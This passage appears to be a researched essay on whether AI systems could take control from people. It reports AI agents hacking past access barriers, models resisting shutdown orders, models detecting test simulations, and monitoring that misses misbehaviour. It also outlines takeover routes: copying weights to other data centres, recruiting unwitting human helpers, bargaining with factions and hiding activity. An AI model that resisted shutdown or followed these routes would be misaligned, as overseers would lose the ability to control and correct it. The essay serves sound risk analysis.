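The evidence on whether AI systems keep pursuing their goals when told to stop is mixed. OpenAI's agents repeatedly got around technical barriers, but people rarely told them to stop. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their login details no longer worked, and others waited for the service to recover. In the Palisade tests, models that were asked to shut down often resisted until the instructions were clear enough. A model that stops when clearly ordered to is much less dangerous than one that treats the order as another barrier to get around,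 and we can't tell from the incidents which kind OpenAI's agents were.

### An experiment that could settle it

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Researchers could help to tell those motives apart by giving the same model an impossible task in a sealed copy of the test environment and changing one thing at a time, because the results would differ depending on which of the main explanations is right.

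| Change to the test | If the model follows instructions | If it pursues a high score | If it has aims beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear ban on attacking other systems | Attacks stop | Attacks continue if they might pay | Attacks continue |
| Full marks for reporting that the task is impossible | Little change | Attacks stop | Attacks continue |
| An order to stop, after the score is final | The model stops | The model stops | The model may carry on |

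LeCun's reading would gain the most support if a clear ban stopped the attacks. The instructions in the Hugging Face case already limited the permitted method, which counts against his reading, but without the exact prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how clearly they ruled out attacks on other systems. If a ban did not stop the attacks but full marks for an honest report did, the pursuit of a high score would be the better explanation. If the attacks continued after the score was final, that would be the first good evidence that the AI had an aim that lasted beyond the task.

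However, a test shows how a model would act on real systems only if the model believes the test environment is real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how far the 30% figure applies to real systems.

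## What taking control from people would require

The fourth premise of the imitation argument is that AI could take over only if it had both the ability and goals of its own. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, works out what the ability would involve. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, looks for three properties in a system:

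- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans for reaching its objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is accurate enough to show what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

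Carlsmith deliberately makes the first condition easy to meet. A system doesn't have to match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. The second condition is based on human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, but it doesn't require any particular process inside the machine. The process only has to be close enough to planning that people can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a planner. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, qualifies, while a thermostat doesn't. AlphaGo fails the third condition because its model covers only the Go board. A strategically aware system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Today's chatbots can discuss that question at length, but a system meets the condition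 only if it also uses such knowledge in its plans.

A system with all three properties might still never take over. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at 65%. Given that, he put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, and the chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones at 40%. He then gave 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage, and 40% to this growing until practically all of humanity had permanently lost power:

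0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements, but the multiplication shows how many things have to go wrong besides the machines becoming capable enough.

Governments usually speak of "loss of control", which is a broader idea than takeover. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, regaining control after losing it can be expensive or even impossible. It would be a takeover only if regaining control were impossible. Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously. Loss of control becomes more likely if an AI system's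 goals conflict with what developers, users or society want, wherever those goals came from.

Combined with the definition of takeover, these accounts suggest the following list.

| What a takeover would require | Does it depend on likeness to people? |
|---|---|
| Superior ability in some fields that bring power | No, only results count |
| Plans that hold up over long periods | No |
| Knowledge of what power over people can achieve | No, though human writing is a good source of it |
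| Influence over people | Partly, because it takes fluent conversation |
| Goals that the system pursues against resistance | No |
| Access to computers, money or machines | No |
| Electricity, chips and repairs that people can't cut off | No |

Influence is the only requirement that depends on resembling people, and it requires an AI system to behave like them, not to share their mechanism or motives. A defender of the imitation argument could still claim that a machine unlike a brain will never meet one of the other requirements. That is a claim about what AI systems can do, and there is now a good deal of evidence about the main abilities they would need.

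### Long tasks and computer attacks

METR estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. The uncertainty range is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

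Succeeding half the time is not very reliable. If a plan consisted of five such tasks in a row, the chance of completing all of them would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But AI systems can make many attempts at once. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This helps with work where failure does little harm, such as looking for flaws in a copy of a program. It helps much less with seizing power, because the first failed attempt would probably put people on their guard.

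The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks tested Mythos and other new models and found that three weeks of the models' analysis matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The models sometimes combined several minor flaws into one serious attack. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers are alarmed, but models from several developers did break into real companies' systems in the incidents of 2026.

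Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who wrote the sceptical article in Live Science, accepts that attacks using AI could severely disrupt hospitals, banks and power networks. He doubts that they could threaten humanity's existence, because large parts of the world are only loosely connected to the internet. Disrupting something is also easier than controlling it. An attacker who wants to run a bank, rather than just knock out its computers, must keep them working while the bank's staff try to lock the intruder out.

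### Persuading people

Rogoyski thinks AI would be most likely to gain control by misleading people and manipulating institutions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people persuaded others in almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI system or a person who was trying to persuade them.

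The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

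The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per reply, whereas the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and kept people waiting less than a second. Participants rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like, so in this experiment AI was more persuasive when it behaved less like a person.

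The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The total number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, so people were not simply responding to the facts.

The AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give money. Participants in another experiment received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

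Most of the persuasive effect wears off within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

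The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the most important question about AI persuasion is whether AI can get people to act against their own interests, and that most experiments don't test this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not be much better at this than trained people. The charity experiment doesn't refute their prediction, because no one could lose more than £1 and many people like giving to charity.

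An AI system might need only a few helpers. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly do something harmful for it, it could find about 100 of them by approaching a million people. But if one person in 100 reported the approach, there would also be 10,000 reports. The AI would be safer asking people to do things that look harmless, such as renting a server or delivering a parcel.

### Copies, speed and shared learning

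Hinton argues that digital systems have large advantages because they differ from brains. A person's knowledge depends on the connections in their own brain, which nobody can copy into another brain. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking, writing and demonstrating. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, which any suitable computer can store and use.

Copies of a model can also pool what they learn. Suppose that *n* copies start with the same weights and each trains on different data. Training would change a given weight by Δ₁ in the first copy, by Δ₂ in the second, and so on. Every copy then applies the average change:

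new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The copies are identical again, and each has learned from data that only the others processed. Developers already train large models this way on thousands of chips at once.

Hinton often compares this with conversation, in which a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. A person who spoke a sentence every five seconds would need about 2,500 years to convey that much, but two computers with a fast connection could exchange it in minutes.

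Carlsmith adds that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as many. This does not mean that AI thinks ten million times as fast, because a large language model needs hundreds of billions of operations for each token. But a computer can be as big as a warehouse, without the limit that the skull puts on a brain's size.

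Michael Jordan, the Berkeley computer scientist who blamed the summer's incidents on bad engineering, calls Hinton's argument science fiction. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026), he says Hinton believes that we have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. According to Jordan's summary, the argument is that we could then make as many copies as we wanted and combine what they learned, which would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan says none of these steps is credible.

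He has good reason for his claim about the brain, since today's networks reproduce little of how it works. But any neural network can be copied, and its copies can pool what they learn, whether or not it resembles a brain. Copying is routine, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model. Copies routinely pool what they learn during training, but pooling is much more limited afterwards because developers normally freeze the weights. Deployed agents can share only text and files, as OpenAI's did on their message board.

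Jordan's most convincing doubts are about exponential growth. Copies that see the same things learn the same things. Even if each copy measures something independently, the error in the average shrinks only with the square root of their number, so 10,000 copies are 100 times as precise as one. If they all make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce it. Copying also doesn't speed up a slow laboratory experiment. Hinton's argument gives good reason to expect that machines unlike brains can have great advantages over people, but copying them and pooling what they learn doesn't by itself guarantee superintelligence.

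### Electricity, chips and technicians

AI systems depend on people to keep them running. Rogoyski lists their needs as electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains, many of which are scarce and fragile. He writes that in most scenarios a hostile machine would stop if people cut off the power or disconnected the network. He adds that a truly intelligent system might see that destroying the industry that sustains it would be self-defeating.

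AI's dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it could soon wipe them out and keep running without them. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could gain control, because rulers usually depend on the people they rule. Needing farmers for food gives a king a reason to keep them farming, but no reason to give up power.

Cutting the power also works only if people know where the system is running. A model with two trillion weights takes up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another data centre in about nine hours. Running it there would require about 50 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model would have to rent or steal them, and the owners might notice. People could shut down whole data centres as a last resort, but hospitals and banks use them too. Whoever gave the order would have to accept enormous disruption,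 perhaps before they were certain of the danger. Christiano likewise argues in his second Toronto lecture that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents.

AI might not need its own robots if people did the physical work. It could pay them with money it had earned or stolen, and a technician could replace a faulty chip without knowing who ordered the repair. It could also offer a group of people something they wanted. Carl Shulman, a researcher Patel interviewed, lists bargaining with human factions as a possible route to a takeover, along with hacking and controlling robots.

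Small groups have sometimes gained power with the help of allies. When Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, he had roughly a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of whom wanted to be free of Aztec rule. Unlike Cortés's allies, an AI's partners might be able to switch it off, at least at first, so it would have to remain useful to them or hide what it was doing.

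People may already be doing much of what such an AI would want. The biophysicist and writer Gregory Stock makes this point in a book extract, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (Stock, 2026), noting that countries compete to build data centres, power plants and chip factories. He imagines an AI that waits a century while people hand over transport, trade, factories and food to it. It then switches itself off, and the world that depends on it goes dark. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but his story shows that people could one day depend on AI, the reverse of the dependence Rogoyski describes.

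### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that society can withhold power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, from even a very capable system. A brilliant hacker in a cell without a computer can't hack anything. They recommend the familiar safeguards of giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.

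Carlsmith, who takes the danger of takeover seriously, agrees that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. People often point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. He replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can steer much of how they build and train AI.

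However, some abilities help a system get power that people withhold. For example, OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet, but they hacked their way onto it. A persuasive system could talk people into giving it access. A record of reliable work is also weaker evidence that a system can be trusted if the system can tell when people are testing it.

Developers are voluntarily giving AI systems access. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes Anthropic's October 2026 filing with the US financial regulator, made before its planned sale of shares. In it, Anthropic says that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out research, including research on AI safety. Anthropic also admits that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of the models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes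 a critic as saying that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu writes that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He wants developers to stop optimising models for crude scores and to build systems for specific fields. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards, these measures could plausibly prevent a takeover. But they depend on developers adopting them, and developers have strong commercial reasons to give agents more access and less supervision.

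### Limited ability as a safeguard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its first claim is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they aren't very good at doing harm unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might be better at this than it believes.

METR reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples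 that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues' judgement supports the claim that AI cannot take over yet, but not the stronger claim that it cannot do so at all. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but protection that relies on a model being weak disappears when the model becomes stronger.

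That could happen sooner if AI speeds up AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a second METR report from the same day. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but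 said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

If AI progress doubled in pace, models would become capable of a takeover in half the time, for example in two years instead of four. Nobody knows how long it would have taken at the old pace. According to Mother Jones, most people in the field who fear such extreme risks still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

### Losing control without a takeover attempt

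All the routes to takeover described so far involve AI systems that pursue something against people's wishes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system tried to take it.

Companies have always needed workers and customers, and governments have always needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, leave or refuse to fight. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would need people less. Any that kept relying on people might lose out to competitors that didn't, so the change could continue even if hardly anyone wanted it.

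Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 10%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments can often ignore their citizens. Culture might change in a similar way if AI wrote most of what people read. People would then find it harder to notice what they were losing or to agree on a response.

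The process has hardly begun and may never get that far. ASIS International, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, says that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI, meaning that AI could affect them but will not necessarily replace them. People still have votes, courts and armies, and a slow change leaves time to use them.

The AI systems in this scenario don't need a desire for power, a survival instinct or human-like understanding. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but warns that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. Denning's worry about networks of fairly unintelligent machines doesn't depend on machine motives either.

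A defender of the imitation argument can reply that gradual disempowerment wouldn't be a takeover by AI. People already can't give up electricity without disaster, yet nobody thinks electricity has taken over. If people hand over their work and decisions to AI until they can't get them back, people, companies and governments will have caused the loss themselves.

The comparison with electricity holds only as long as AI supplies work and people still decide who gets a loan, which laws to pass and where to send the police. If AI systems made these decisions and people could no longer reverse them, the systems would control decisive parts of society, and that would be a takeover however it came about. Christiano's definition is slightly narrower because it requires AI systems to be pursuing goals, but they could meet it by pursuing goals that companies and governments had given them.

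The fourth premise is therefore plausible only if "goals of its own" means resistant goals. Carlsmith thinks harm without power-seeking is easier to contain, because a system that doesn't seek power won't try to keep it when people want it back. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario suggests, however, that in a gradual loss of control some of the resistance might come from the systems' owners, or from governments afraid of falling behind a rival.

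Even if a parliament overcame that resistance and voted to take the decisions back, it would need officials, police and perhaps soldiers to enforce the vote. If AI systems did most of those jobs by then, the result would depend on whether they obeyed the vote or kept doing their old tasks.
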